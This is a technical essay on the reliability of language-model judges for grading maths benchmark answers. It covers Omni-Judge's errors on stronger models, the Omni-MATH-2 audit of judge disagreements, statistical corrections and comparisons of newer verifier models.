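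Omni-Judge's human check is also too small for this purpose. It probably contains only about 31 correct answers, so an estimate of s = 0.88 would have a margin of error of about 11 points. If the measured score is 79.9%, the corrected score is 90% with s = 0.88, 96% with s = 0.83 and 85% with s = 0.93. With all the uncertainty included, the corrected score would be roughly 90% plus or minus 13 points. Having people grade 100 of the new model's responses instead would give a margin of about six points.

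If human graders are available, the judge may not be needed. Lee and colleagues compare using a fixed number of human labels to measure the judge's errors and correct its scores with using them to estimate the tested model's accuracy directly. Under their comparison, with the assumed values of s and c and unlimited machine grading, the corrected judge is more precise for models with true accuracy between about 12% and 82%. With 300 labels and a model at 35%, the corrected judge's margin of error is about four points, against 5.4 for direct human grading. For a model at 90%, direct grading is more precise, with a margin of 3.4 points against 4.5.

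The most serious difficulty is that s and c may differ between tested models, and for Omni-Judge they do. If they were constant, agreement would be ps + (1 − p)c, a straight line in p. But agreement is 95.8% for Mathstral-7B at p = 0.19, 82.2% for Llama-3.1-70B at 0.24 and 94.0% for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 at 0.26. Sampling error can't explain how far these three points are from any straight line. A correction based on all eight models would therefore be wrong for at least some of them.

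A shared correction can even rank two models in the wrong order. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, where Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with s + c − 1 at 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Its uncorrected scores put Qwen 12.7 points ahead. Correcting both models with the same s and c increased Qwen's false lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. The interval excluded the true difference because it didn't account for the judge's different error rates on the two models.

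Omni-Judge is much better than that judge. Its estimated kappas range from 0.51 to 0.86. These are also estimates of s + c − 1, because kappa equals s + c − 1 when both graders accept the same share of answers. The variation is still large enough to distort a comparison between models with similar scores.

The alternative is to label some responses from each tested model. In its simplest form, prediction-powered inference takes the judge's average score on all of a model's responses and adds the average difference between the human and judge grades on a labelled sample. If people accept 90% of the sample and the judge accepts 81%, the correction is +9 points. Fiedler found that a refined version, which gives the judge less weight when its verdicts are less informative, was the most reliable method tested. On the biology questions, this version put Gemma ahead but overestimated the lead at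 about 14 points. Prediction-powered inference also requires more human labelling, because every new tested model needs its own labels. The labelled responses must be representative, since a sample with too many easy problems would give the wrong correction.

### What an agreement report should contain

The most useful addition to Omni-Judge's published results would be a confusion table, which counts how many correct and wrong answers the judge accepts and rejects. Readers could use it to calculate s, c, kappa and the expected error for a model of any strength. Gao and colleagues published a table like this comparing their rule-based matcher with GPT-4o, but not one for Omni-Judge.

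Each tested model should have its own table because Omni-Judge's errors vary so much between models. Results by difficulty matter for a similar reason. GPT-4o accepted 82% of o1-mini's answers to problems in the easiest quarter of the difficulty scale and 43% in the hardest quarter. Even if s and c were the same at every difficulty, the formula would reduce those scores to about 74% and 42%, so o1-mini's performance would appear to fall less steeply than it does. If Omni-Judge is also less accurate on hard problems, the distortion will be different.

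Human labels are necessary because errors that the student copied from GPT-4o count as agreement with it. When overall agreement is around 90%, its margin of error is about six points with 100 labels, three with 400 and two with 900. Only the correct answers in the sample count towards the estimate of s, and s matters far more than c when the tested model is strong. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend labelling more correct answers than wrong ones when the measured score is high.

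*AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents' memory, comes closer to this standard. At least two people graded each of 300 responses, with a third settling disagreements, and the paper includes a confusion table. The judge matched the human labels on 92.67% of responses (95% interval of about 89% to 95%). But all 300 responses came from one model, GPT-5.2, so the check can't show whether the judge grades other models' responses the same way.

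Fiedler recommends reporting s, c and s + c − 1 with confidence intervals, and also the difference in s + c − 1 when comparing two models. The report should also specify what each interval covers. Omni-Judge's interval of 90.3% to 92.1% accounts only for the limited number of test cases, not for GPT-4o's own errors or the possibility that a new model's answers will be harder to grade.

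## Finding where a distilled judge goes wrong on stronger models

The eight models in Omni-Judge's original test solved between 19% and 61% of Omni-MATH. By late 2025, leading models solved more than 80%. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues released Omni-MATH-2, a cleaned version of the benchmark, and graded five of the newer models on it with both Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini. The choice of judge changed which model ranked first. Two mathematicians then read a sample of the answers on which the judges disagreed and found that Omni-Judge was nearly always wrong.

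### Cleaning the benchmark

Ballon and colleagues first rewrote the problem statements so that they all compiled in LaTeX. A PhD-level mathematician then read every problem twice, checking that it contained enough information to be solved and that a judge could grade it against a stored answer. Some problems had lost a figure or their multiple-choice options. In others, parts (a), (b) and (c) of one question had become separate entries, so (b) and (c) lacked their background. The mathematician looked for the missing material online or with GPT-5.1. In total, 647 of the 4,428 problems (14.6%) needed an edit, including both LaTeX repairs and restored text.

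The mathematician also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) that don't suit an answer-comparison judge. Of these, 115 ask for a proof, 61 had a figure in the original competition, and 54 ask for an estimate. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Card for Omni-MATH-2*, describe 25 of the tagged problems as degenerate, for example because they are duplicates, are empty or have no reference answer. Some problems have more than one tag, so the counts add up to more than 247. Removing the tagged problems leaves a filtered set of 4,181.

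Many of the tagged problems should not have been in Omni-MATH. Gao and colleagues described the benchmark as text-only, and their annotators were supposed to exclude proofs.

### Five newer models under two judges

Both judges graded the same answers to the 4,181 problems.

| Tested model | Score under Omni-Judge | Score under GPT-5 mini | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.99% | 86.87% | +0.12 |
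| GPT-5 | 83.47% | 84.53% | −1.06 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.43% | 89.93% | −6.50 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 77.45% | 82.95% | −5.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.93% | 79.29% | −4.36 |

Gemini 3 Pro ranks third under Omni-Judge, about two answers behind GPT-5, and first under GPT-5 mini. Omni-Judge scores Kimi K2 Thinking 3.6 points above Gemini, while GPT-5 mini scores it 3.1 points below. The two models' 95% intervals don't overlap under either judge, so each judge's scores seem to show a clear difference, but they favour opposite models. The intervals account for the limited number of problems but not for the judge's errors.

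The other four models keep their order. Omni-Judge still separates Claude and DeepSeek from the leading three models, but it can't reliably rank those three. Ballon and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that it can't differentiate between the models' abilities.

The effect of changing judges also depends on problem difficulty. The table shows Omni-Judge's score minus GPT-5 mini's, in percentage points, for each quarter of the difficulty scale.

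| Tested model | Easiest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −1.5 | −1.4 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| GPT-5 | −2.3 | −2.0 | −1.6 | +2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −3.3 | −4.7 | −8.7 | −12.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | −3.1 | −4.7 | −5.9 | −9.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −2.5 | −3.9 | −5.7 | −6.7 |

On the hardest quarter of the problems, switching the judge from GPT-5 mini to Omni-Judge lowers Gemini's score by 12 points and raises Kimi's by almost 4. The difference between the two judges' scores is largest in calculus for four of the five models, reaching 11.7 points for DeepSeek. This is unsurprising, since calculus answers often have several correct forms.

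### The audit of 100 disagreements

The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. To find out which judge was wrong, two PhD-level mathematicians examined a sample of 100. They decided whether each answer was mathematically correct, even if that meant overruling the reference answer, and recorded why the judge had gone wrong.

| | Omni-Judge | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 86 | 12 |
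| Misjudged equivalence | 75 | 1 |
| Didn't follow its instructions | 10 | 1 |
| Fault in the dataset | 5 | 9 |
| Extracted the wrong answer | 2 | 0 |
| Unclear | 0 | 1 |

The counts of reasons for Omni-Judge's errors add up to 92, so some errors seem to have more than one reason. Excluding errors caused by the dataset, Omni-Judge was wrong in 81 of 84 disagreements and GPT-5 mini in the other three. This gives the paper's headline figure of 96.4% (95% interval of about 90% to 99%).

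The 96.4% is a share of the disagreements, not an overall error rate. The judges agreed on the other 3,843 of GPT-5's answers, and most of those verdicts are probably right. If the sample is typical, Omni-Judge was wrong on about 86% of the 338 disagreements, which is 291 answers, or 7.0% of the total. GPT-5 mini was wrong on about 41 answers (1.0%). Both error rates are too low if the judges sometimes made the same mistake.

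### Errors that cancel

The 338 disagreements are 8.1% of GPT-5's answers. Omni-Judge disagreed with GPT-4o on 8.7% of answers in its original test, so by this measure it did no worse on GPT-5. Yet GPT-5's two scores differ by only 1.06 points, or about 44 answers.

Let x be the number of answers that only GPT-5 mini accepted and y the number that only Omni-Judge accepted. Then x + y = 338 and x − y ≈ 44, so x is about 191 and y about 147. The rest of the table follows from the scores, assuming both judges returned a verdict on every answer.

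| | GPT-5 mini accepts | GPT-5 mini rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Judge accepts | 3,343 | 147 | 3,490 |
| Omni-Judge rejects | 191 | 500 | 691 |
| Total | 3,534 | 647 | 4,181 |

Omni-Judge rejected only 5.4% of the answers that GPT-5 mini accepted, but accepted 147 (22.7%) of those it rejected. GPT-5 mini was wrong about some of the 147, but even if they include all of its estimated 41 errors, Omni-Judge still accepted about 106 of 606 wrong answers, or 17%. The equivalent rate in the original test can't have been above about 13%, because GPT-4o rejected about 65% of the answers there and Omni-Judge disagreed with it on only 8.7% of all answers. The rate may be higher here because a strong model's wrong answers look more like the reference, with the right form and a plausible size.

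Omni-Judge's score for GPT-5 is therefore nearly right only because many false acceptances offset many false rejections. The same may be true of Kimi, because its two scores differ by about five answers, which could come from five disagreements or several hundred.

The errors don't cancel for Gemini. The 6.5-point gap means that Omni-Judge rejected at least 272 (7.2%) of the Gemini answers that GPT-5 mini accepted. Even this minimum is higher than the rate for GPT-5, so no single pair of error rates would correct both models' scores.

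Small judges often accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. In *SLMJury*, 60–65% of the errors made by the three best judges giving quick verdicts were false acceptances. Some of their false rejections came from competition problems where a correct solution used uncommon notation.

### Why the errors matter more at higher scores

A judge's 7% error rate matters more when the tested model is strong. If a model gets 30% of problems right, 70 of every 100 answers are wrong, and the judge's seven bad verdicts are few by comparison. If it gets 90% right, only ten answers are wrong, so the judge makes almost as many mistakes as the model. False rejections also have more weight in the measured-accuracy formula for a strong model, because most of its answers are correct.

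The newer models' scores are also closer together. The 15 models that Gao and colleagues evaluated scored from 14% to 61%, a range of more than 46 points. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, the five newer models' scores span 10.6 points. Changing the judge moves these scores by +0.1 to −6.5 points, a variation more than half as large as the range between the models.

If o1-mini had lost 6.5 points in 2024, its score would have fallen from 60.5% to 54.0%, still ahead of o1-preview's 52.6% and in first place. The same loss moves Gemini from first place to third.

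### A hard equivalence

Omni-Judge's errors on equivalence range from trivial to difficult. In the easy cone-height case, it failed to recognise a rearranged fraction. The rounding-function case is much harder. The problem asks for the smallest possible sum of min(aᵢ, 2i − 1) when a₁ to aₙ are the numbers 1 to n in some order. Omni-Judge rejected n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, because the reference answer was the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1).

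To confirm that these are equal, note that 2i − 1 is the smaller term as long as i is at most (n + 2)/3. Let q be the largest such i. The first q terms are the odd numbers 1, 3, 5 and so on, which add up to q². The remaining terms count down from n − q to 1 and add up to (n − q)(n − q + 1)/2. The value of q depends on the remainder when n is divided by 3, so there are three cases:

- If n = 3t, then q = t and the total is 3t² + t, which is exactly n(n + 1)/3.
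- If n = 3t + 1, then q = t + 1 and the total is 3t² + 3t + 1. This is n(n + 1)/3 plus 1/3, which is why the formula has to round up.
- If n = 3t + 2, then q = t + 1 and the total is (t + 1)(3t + 2), again exactly n(n + 1)/3.

GPT-5 mini found the two answers equivalent by splitting the sum at the same point. Omni-Judge would have had to do all of this before writing its verdict, with no space to write out its working. The two mathematicians used a group of language models to help verify the equivalence. As a quick first check, a program could calculate both expressions for n from 1 to 100, which would expose most false matches.

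### Wrong reference answers

The audit by Ballon and colleagues found some bad reference answers, though it wasn't meant to check them. Of the 100 disagreements in the audit, 11 involved a wrong or incomplete reference and three involved an ambiguous problem. If the sample is typical, about 37 of the full 338 disagreements involve bad references. There may be more among the problems where the judges agreed.

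Gao and colleagues checked a sample of 150 problems from an online forum, their least reliable source, and reported 97.3% accuracy. At that rate, there would be about 24 errors among the 888 forum problems.

One bad reference lists only four pairs (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n², where GPT-5 correctly gave an infinite family. The reference's stored solution proves that the pair with the smallest m + n must contain a 1, then presents the pairs containing a 1 as the complete list. It misses the larger solutions. If (m, n) is a solution, so is (n, 5n − m), which turns (1, 2) into (2, 9), then (9, 43), and so on.

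Omni-Judge accepted GPT-5's answer for an invalid reason, while GPT-5 mini rejected it for not matching the reference. The audit measured mathematical correctness, so it scored Omni-Judge as right and GPT-5 mini as wrong. If it had measured agreement with the reference, the scores would have been reversed. Faults in the dataset caused nine of GPT-5 mini's 12 errors, so a better judge wouldn't fix most of them.

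### Problems that neither judge can grade properly

A separate difficulty is that many of the tagged problems shouldn't be graded by comparing final answers. For 28 of the 61 problems with figures, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and a manual check confirmed this each time. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong, so a tested model would have scored better by guessing.

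One of the proof problems takes any twice continuously differentiable function h on the plane and numbers d > r > 0. It asks for a proof or disproof that the integral of y·∂h/∂x − x·∂h/∂y is zero over the interior of some circle of radius r centred at distance d from the origin. GPT-5's proof moves the disc around the origin. This integral is the rate at which the integral of h over the disc changes. After a full turn, the integral of h returns to its starting value, so the rate must be zero somewhere. GPT-5's final answer was "True", while the reference answer is "Proven: such a circle S exists". Omni-Judge rejected the response on the grounds that it hadn't shown that the circle exists. Accepting "True" wouldn't have been much better, since a model can write that without proving anything.

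Estimation problems award points for closeness. One asks how many integers up to a million can be written as ab with a ≤ b ≤ 4a/3, and scores an estimate A against the true count C as 25 − 65|A − C|/min(A, C). The true count is 130,348 and GPT-5 estimated 143,498, which earns 18.4 of the 25 points. Omni-Judge marked this estimate wrong because the numbers differ. The two judges agreed on 88% of GPT-5's estimates, but both often rejected good ones, so their agreement doesn't show that they were accurate.

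A model can get a degenerate problem right without being able to work out the answer. One such problem asks for the smallest positive integer that doesn't appear in any problem of a particular 2023 competition. GPT-5 couldn't work this out without seeing the competition's problems, but it correctly answered 22. Ballon and colleagues suggest that the competition may have been in its training data.

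Across all five models, Omni-Judge and GPT-5 mini disagreed on 176 answers to tagged problems. Omni-Judge was wrong on 64.8% of these answers and GPT-5 mini on 6.8%. The rest were too ambiguous to decide or had no reference answer. A stronger judge therefore helps even on tagged problems, but replacing the judge can't restore a missing figure or award partial credit.

### Could truncation explain the errors?

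Ballon and colleagues ran Omni-Judge in LM Studio, a program for running open models locally, with a combined input and output limit of 4,096 tokens. Reserving 300 tokens for the report leaves about 3,800 for the instructions, worked examples, problem, reference answer and response. A response that doesn't fit could lose its final answer, and Omni-Judge would then probably reject the response.

When text exceeds the context limit, LM Studio can be set to stop, cut out the middle, or discard the oldest messages. Ballon and colleagues don't report which setting they used or how many responses were too long. According to LM Studio's *get context length*, a model that exceeds its limit will behave erratically.

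Truncation is an unlikely explanation for Omni-Judge's errors on GPT-5. The seven GPT-5 responses printed in the paper are only 11 to 796 tokens long, because they leave out the model's hidden reasoning. In the audit, only two of Omni-Judge's errors involved extracting the wrong answer, and truncation should cause many more errors of that kind because it cuts off the end of the response.

Truncation is a less certain explanation for the other models' scores. The scores Omni-Judge gives Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude fall further below the ones GPT-5 mini gives them as the problems get harder. Truncation would cause this pattern if those models write longer solutions to harder problems. Counting the tokens in their responses would show how many went over the limit. Omni-Judge's base model can accept much longer inputs, so anyone with the responses could regrade the long ones with a higher limit.

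The 300-token output limit, which is also the setting on the *Omni-Judge* card, matters less because the verdict comes before the justification.

### Other limits of the comparison

GPT-5 mini used a different prompt, adapted from the Humanity's Last Exam benchmark's, and wrote its reasoning before its verdict. The study therefore compares two complete grading set-ups and can't separate the effects of model size, reasoning and prompt wording. It does show that the Omni-Judge set-up made far more errors on GPT-5's answers, which is enough for someone deciding whether to trust its scores.

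The audit covered only GPT-5's answers, so Gemini's move to first place depends on GPT-5 mini being about as accurate on Gemini's and Kimi's answers as on GPT-5's. GPT-5 mini ranked GPT-5 one place lower than Omni-Judge did, although it might be expected to favour a model from the same developer and family. GPT-5 mini put Gemini 3.1 points ahead of Kimi, a gap of about 128 answers. Reading 100 disagreements for each of these two models would be a good test of that lead.

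Ballon and colleagues may also have given Omni-Judge an easier test than most users would. About 80% of Omni-MATH's problems were in Omni-Judge's training set, with the same reference answers but responses from other models. It would not have trained on the problems in a new benchmark.

### Evidence from later and related work

In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges get worse on stronger models' responses. They trained judges on weak models' responses to olympiad-style maths problems, then tested them on responses from stronger models. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and the stronger ones solved 42% to 50%. Each judge had to pick the correct response from a pair, without a reference answer.

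All nine combinations of base model and training method lost 0.9 to 6.2 points of accuracy on the stronger models. The combination most like Omni-Judge, Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary fine-tuning on correct judgements, lost 4.1 points. Training on the stronger responses instead raised accuracy by only 0.3 points with this method, but by 7.0 points with direct preference optimisation, which trains the judge on good and bad judgements of the same case. The same Llama judge, trained on weak responses, was also 2.1 points less accurate on new problems than on new responses to problems it had trained on.

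These judges had to find the correct response without being given the answer, so the losses may not be the same size for Omni-Judge. Still, the losses make it more plausible that Omni-Judge's problems on newer models come partly from training on older ones.

Gao and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the Omni-MATH-2 study, and nobody seems to have repeated its audit. The closest independent comparison is in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026), which tests a way to interrupt unproductive reasoning in a compressed 1.5-billion-parameter model. Ettifouri and colleagues graded the model's Omni-MATH answers with simple rules, left the difficult cases to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and then graded all the answers again with Omni-Judge.

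The two pipelines agreed on only 70.47% of 3,332 answers. The unmodified model scored 16.67% under the main pipeline and 35.60% under Omni-Judge. That difference means Omni-Judge accepted at least 23% of the answers the main pipeline rejected, close to the 22.7% for GPT-5. Nobody checked the disagreements by hand, so some of the gap could come from errors in the main pipeline. The model's responses also averaged almost 6,900 tokens per problem, far longer than most of the responses Omni-Judge was trained on.

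The estimated effect of the new method was −0.07 points under both judges. The choice of judge could hardly have changed this estimate, because the method intervened in only 4.6% of cases and left every other response identical. Two unrelated models don't share most of their responses, so the choice of judge could have a larger effect on the estimated difference between them.

Rankings can be more stable when the models' scores are further apart. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models under several judges on maths problems from Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, but the broad order of the models changed little. The judge also had a different role, because it could affect the solving process over up to 20 turns.

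Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about Omni-MATH. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) excludes problems that depend on a figure and problems whose reference answer describes a family of solutions. Excluding the second kind makes automatic scoring easier but removes some of the problems that most need a judge model. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) uses the filtered set of 4,181 problems to study how models review each other's work. That set still contains the wrong reference answers that the audit found, unless someone has corrected them since.

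### How to audit a judge

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) includes a survey of earlier work and concludes that researchers rarely validate automated judges against people. The Omni-MATH-2 study suggests an audit that a small team could carry out in a few days:

1. **Remove unsuitable problems.** Read the problems for missing figures, proofs, estimates and lost context before grading anything. Otherwise the audit will blame the judge for faults in the dataset.
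2. **Check that the judge receives the whole response.** Count the tokens in each complete input and leave room for the report. Set the software to stop on an overflow, and count unreadable reports separately from rejections.
3. **Grade everything with a second, stronger judge.** For each tested model, count the disagreements in each direction. Similar total scores are no reason to skip this, as GPT-5's 191 and 147 show.
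4. **Sample the agreements too.** Take perhaps 50 disagreements in each direction for every model whose rank matters, and about 150 agreements. If none of the 150 is wrong, the error rate among agreements is probably below 2%.
5. **Have two people grade the sample without seeing the verdicts.** They should record separately whether the answer matches the reference and whether it is mathematically correct. They should also note the cause of each error, since a truncated input and a missed equivalence need different repairs.
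6. **Weight the results by the size of each group.** For GPT-5, Omni-Judge's overall error rate is (191e₁ + 147e₂ + 3,843e₃)/4,181. Here e₁ and e₂ are its error rates in the two kinds of disagreement, and e₃ is its error rate where the judges agree. If e₁ and e₂ are both 86%, the total is 7.9% when e₃ is 1% and 9.7% when it is 3%.
7. **Estimate false rejections and false acceptances separately, with intervals.** *A Tale of Two Error Categories* does this with a statistical model that also allows for mistakes and differences of opinion among the human graders.
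8. **Repeat the audit when the tested models change.** A much stronger model, or one that writes much longer responses, needs a new sample.

A smaller check can also be useful. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* checked 100 verdicts per judge by hand, then switched to Gemini 1.5 Pro for school maths despite its higher cost. Gemini had a 4% false-acceptance rate and no false rejections.

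## Choosing a judge and fitting it into a grading pipeline

Omni-Judge made too many errors grading strong models in the Omni-MATH-2 audit to rank the best of them. A team grading maths answers can now use a later judge trained for the task, prompt a general-purpose model, or run a rule-based matcher before either one. In August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared most of these options on four tests, each a set of responses with known verdicts. They didn't include Omni-Judge, but they did test a similar model, xVerify 8B, which also learned from GPT-4o and started from the same Llama model.

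### The four tests

VerifyBench has 2,000 cases in three domains, one of which is maths. VerifyBench-Hard has about 1,000 more difficult ones.

SCI-VerifyBench, built by Zheng and colleagues, has 500 cases each in maths, physics, chemistry, biology and general questions. At least two experts judged each case, and the benchmark includes only cases on which they agreed. In each group, 350 are real responses and 150 are machine-written answers meant to be equivalent to the reference, such as an expanded version of a factorised formula. On a test made of such rewritten answers, GPT-5 got fewer than half right in maths and in physics.

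Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced VerifierBench in *CompassVerifier*. They collected more than 1.3 million responses and discarded those that three Qwen2.5 models all graded the same way. They then set aside the responses on which DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, gave the same verdict under several prompts. People labelled about 5,000 of the rest, and 2,817 of these, including 900 in maths, became the test.

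All of these tests except the basic VerifyBench focus on cases that confuse judges. They are useful for comparing judges, but a judge that scores 85% on one of them should make fewer errors on an ordinary benchmark, where most answers are plain numbers.

### How the options compare

The accuracy figures in the table come from Zhao and colleagues. *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge of the same name that can run calculations. AutoVerifier combines GPT-5.4-Mini, a cheap OpenAI model, with a library of rules.

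| Judge | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (rules only) | 66.95% | 76.00% | 60.32% | 59.92% |
| xVerify 8B | 91.95% | 83.10% | 80.16% | 80.80% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.55% | 87.90% | 86.24% | 90.80% |
| SCI-Verifier-8B | – | 90.30% | 86.28% | 93.01% |
| CoSineVerifier 4B with tools | 96.60% | 91.90% | 89.70% | – |
| Qwen3-4B, AutoVerifier's prompt | 95.40% | 90.39% | 83.64% | 87.82% |
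| GPT-5.4-Mini, ordinary prompt | 96.30% | 90.29% | 86.76% | 90.77% |
| AutoVerifier | 96.75% | 92.43% | 89.92% | 93.11% |

Zhao and colleagues ran the tests for the last three rows themselves. The figures for SCI-Verifier and CoSineVerifier match those their developers published, and the VerifierBench figures for xVerify and CompassVerifier match those of Liu and colleagues. The other xVerify and CompassVerifier figures have no stated source and differ from those in other papers.

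| Judge and test | Zhao and colleagues | Feng and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify 8B, VerifyBench-Hard | 83.1% | 83.3% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| xVerify 8B, SCI-VerifyBench | 80.2% | 78.1% | 75.2% | – |
| CompassVerifier-32B, VerifyBench | 92.6% | 96.3% | – | – |
| CompassVerifier-32B, VerifyBench-Hard | 87.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 89.7% |
| CompassVerifier-32B, SCI-VerifyBench | 86.2% | 85.3% | 78.0% | – |
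| Qwen3-4B, VerifyBench-Hard | 90.4% | 80.3% | 83.4% | – |

The same judge can therefore gain or lose eight to ten points depending on who runs it. Differences in prompts probably explain much of this. When Zheng and colleagues changed their prompt, CompassVerifier-32B went from 78.0% to 81.0% on SCI-VerifyBench. A lead of two or three points between scores from different papers is weak evidence that one judge is better.

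xVerify's drop is much larger than that. It was right on 96.0% and 94.6% of the maths cases in its developers' own two test sets, but on only 80–83% of cases in the three harder tests. Some of the drop comes from the choice of cases, since GPT-4o also falls from about 95% on xVerify's maths tests to 85–86% on VerifyBench-Hard and SCI-VerifyBench.

The maths part of VerifierBench suggests that xVerify 8B and GPT-4o reject many correct answers. With verdicts given immediately, xVerify had an accuracy of 64.3% and an F1 of 42.6%, GPT-4o had 63.9% and 34.9%, and CompassVerifier-32B had 84.1% and 80.8%. If F1 refers to correct responses, these figures imply that the correct responses each judge accepted made up 13% of all the maths cases for xVerify, 10% for GPT-4o and 33% for CompassVerifier. At least 33% of the responses were therefore correct, so xVerify accepted at most 40% of the correct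 ones and GPT-4o at most 29%. GPT-4o also erred mainly by rejecting correct answers on µ-MATH, and xVerify may have learned this tendency from GPT-4o's labels.

GPT-5.4-Mini roughly matches CompassVerifier-32B without any fine-tuning as a judge. Its biggest lead, on VerifyBench, disappears if Feng and colleagues' figure for CompassVerifier is right. On VerifierBench, GPT-5.4-Mini is about one point ahead of CompassVerifier's 89.9%, which is the average weighted by the number of cases in each subject and also what Zheng and colleagues measured. The two appear to tie if CompassVerifier's score is given as 90.8%, the simple average of its four subject scores.

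Special training can still help. CoSineVerifier has only 4 billion parameters, but it beats the prompted GPT-5.4-Mini by 0.3 points on VerifyBench, 1.6 on VerifyBench-Hard and 2.9 on SCI-VerifyBench. Only the lead on SCI-VerifyBench is clearly larger than sampling error, and CoSineVerifier's developers reported all three of its scores.

There is little room left to improve on these tests. Zhao and colleagues read 80 cases where AutoVerifier's model and the benchmark label disagreed, 20 from each test. They attributed 53 to ambiguity or faulty annotation and the other 27 to mistakes by the judge. A judge that scored much higher than AutoVerifier might just be better at reproducing the labels' mistakes.

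### What the newer judges learned from

TIGER-Lab's *general-verifier* is the closest to Omni-Judge in method, because its training data also came from a single commercial model. According to the developers' slides on *General-Reasoner*, Google's Gemini 2.0 answered each question, then wrote a comparison of its answer with the reference, ending in a verdict. The verifier is a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model trained to reproduce these comparisons. Unlike Omni-Judge, it reasons before giving its verdict. However, it was trained on short answers from one model, while xVerify was trained on full responses from 19. Zhao and colleagues didn't test general-verifier, though they used some of TIGER-Lab's training data to develop AutoVerifier's rules.

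CompassVerifier's main labels come from DeepSeek-V3 rather than a commercial teacher. Liu and colleagues trained it on the responses that the Qwen2.5 models disagreed about but DeepSeek-V3 judged consistently. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, so experts checked 5,000 of the labelled examples, sorted the causes of error into more than 20 groups, and turned these into templates for extra training cases. DeepSeek-V3 also rewrote reference answers in equivalent forms, much as GPT-4o did for xVerify, but here an algebra program checked every rewrite, which should have removed most of the false equivalences. For the 7-billion-parameter version, adding the rewritten formulas raised accuracy on VerifierBench from 84.0% to 86.7%, and adding the error templates as well raised it to 87.5%.

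CompassVerifier can give a third verdict, "invalid", for responses that are cut off, repeat endlessly or refuse to answer, and for problems with missing text or a damaged reference answer. This would have been useful on Omni-MATH, where GPT-5 mini marked GPT-5's requests for missing figures as ordinary wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' guidelines class a request for more information as invalid, so a benchmark's maintainers could count these replies separately and find the broken problems. General models do poorly on this three-way task. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 60.0%, compared with 88.3% for CompassVerifier-32B.

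Anyone who uses CompassVerifier also adopts its grading conventions. An answer that equals the reference but isn't fully simplified counts as wrong if the question asked for simplification. If the reference lists several possible answers and the question doesn't ask for all of them, giving any one of them is enough. A benchmark with different conventions would need a different judge, or at least a check of how this one handles such cases.

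Five language models labelled most of SCI-Verifier's 14,000 training cases, and experts labelled the rest. Zheng and colleagues removed cases on which the models strongly disagreed. The remaining labels are more reliable, but the training set loses many of the hardest comparisons. SCI-Verifier first learns to imitate larger models, then trains with reinforcement learning that rewards any reasoning ending in the labelled verdict. It can therefore find arguments that the larger models didn't use, but it still learns any errors in the labels.

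SCI-Verifier is also less sensitive to its instructions than a general model. Switching prompts lowered the 8-billion-parameter version's score on VerifyBench-Hard by 0.6 points, compared with 3.6 for CompassVerifier-32B and 13.3 for a general-purpose 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. This is an advantage for a team without labelled data for testing prompts.

CoSineVerifier's labels come from a longer chain of imitation. Feng and colleagues collected 1.14 million responses and had CompassVerifier-32B and two Qwen3 models grade each one three times. They kept about 63,000 on which the nine verdicts weren't unanimous. When more than three verdicts differed from the rest, OpenAI's commercial model o3 decided by majority vote over several attempts. Some labels therefore reflect the verdicts of CompassVerifier, which had itself learned from DeepSeek-V3. o3 also wrote about 10,000 examples of rare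 errors and the harder questions for reinforcement learning.

CoSineVerifier's main addition is the ability to write a short Python program or call a unit converter and use the result in its decision. This should help in cases like the sum of min(n + 1 − i, 2i − 1) that Omni-Judge failed to match with n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, because a program can quickly compare the two for many values of n.

To learn when to use these tools, the model first imitated 29,339 short examples of successful tool use. Without this stage, it often got stuck calling tools in a loop. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that depended on both the verdict and the use of a tool.

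| | Used a tool | Didn't use a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdict | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wrong verdict | 0 | −0.5 |

CoSineVerifier's accuracy on the cases where it used a tool rose from 76.9% to 90.0% during this stage. It wrote an average of 95 tokens per verdict, about half as many as GPT-4o and less than a tenth as many as Qwen3-4B.

### Rules first, then a judge, then people

Several recent benchmarks use a judge only for answers that a program can't settle. This makes sense because rule-based matchers rarely accept a wrong answer, so most of their errors are correct answers that they reject.

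In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a SymPy program compares the final answer with the reference. If it finds no match or can't decide, Anthropic's Opus 5 grades the response using the reference answer and a worked solution. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) also uses a language model to judge answers that a program has rejected. The prompt tells the judge that the program marked the answer incorrect, which might make the judge more likely to reject it.

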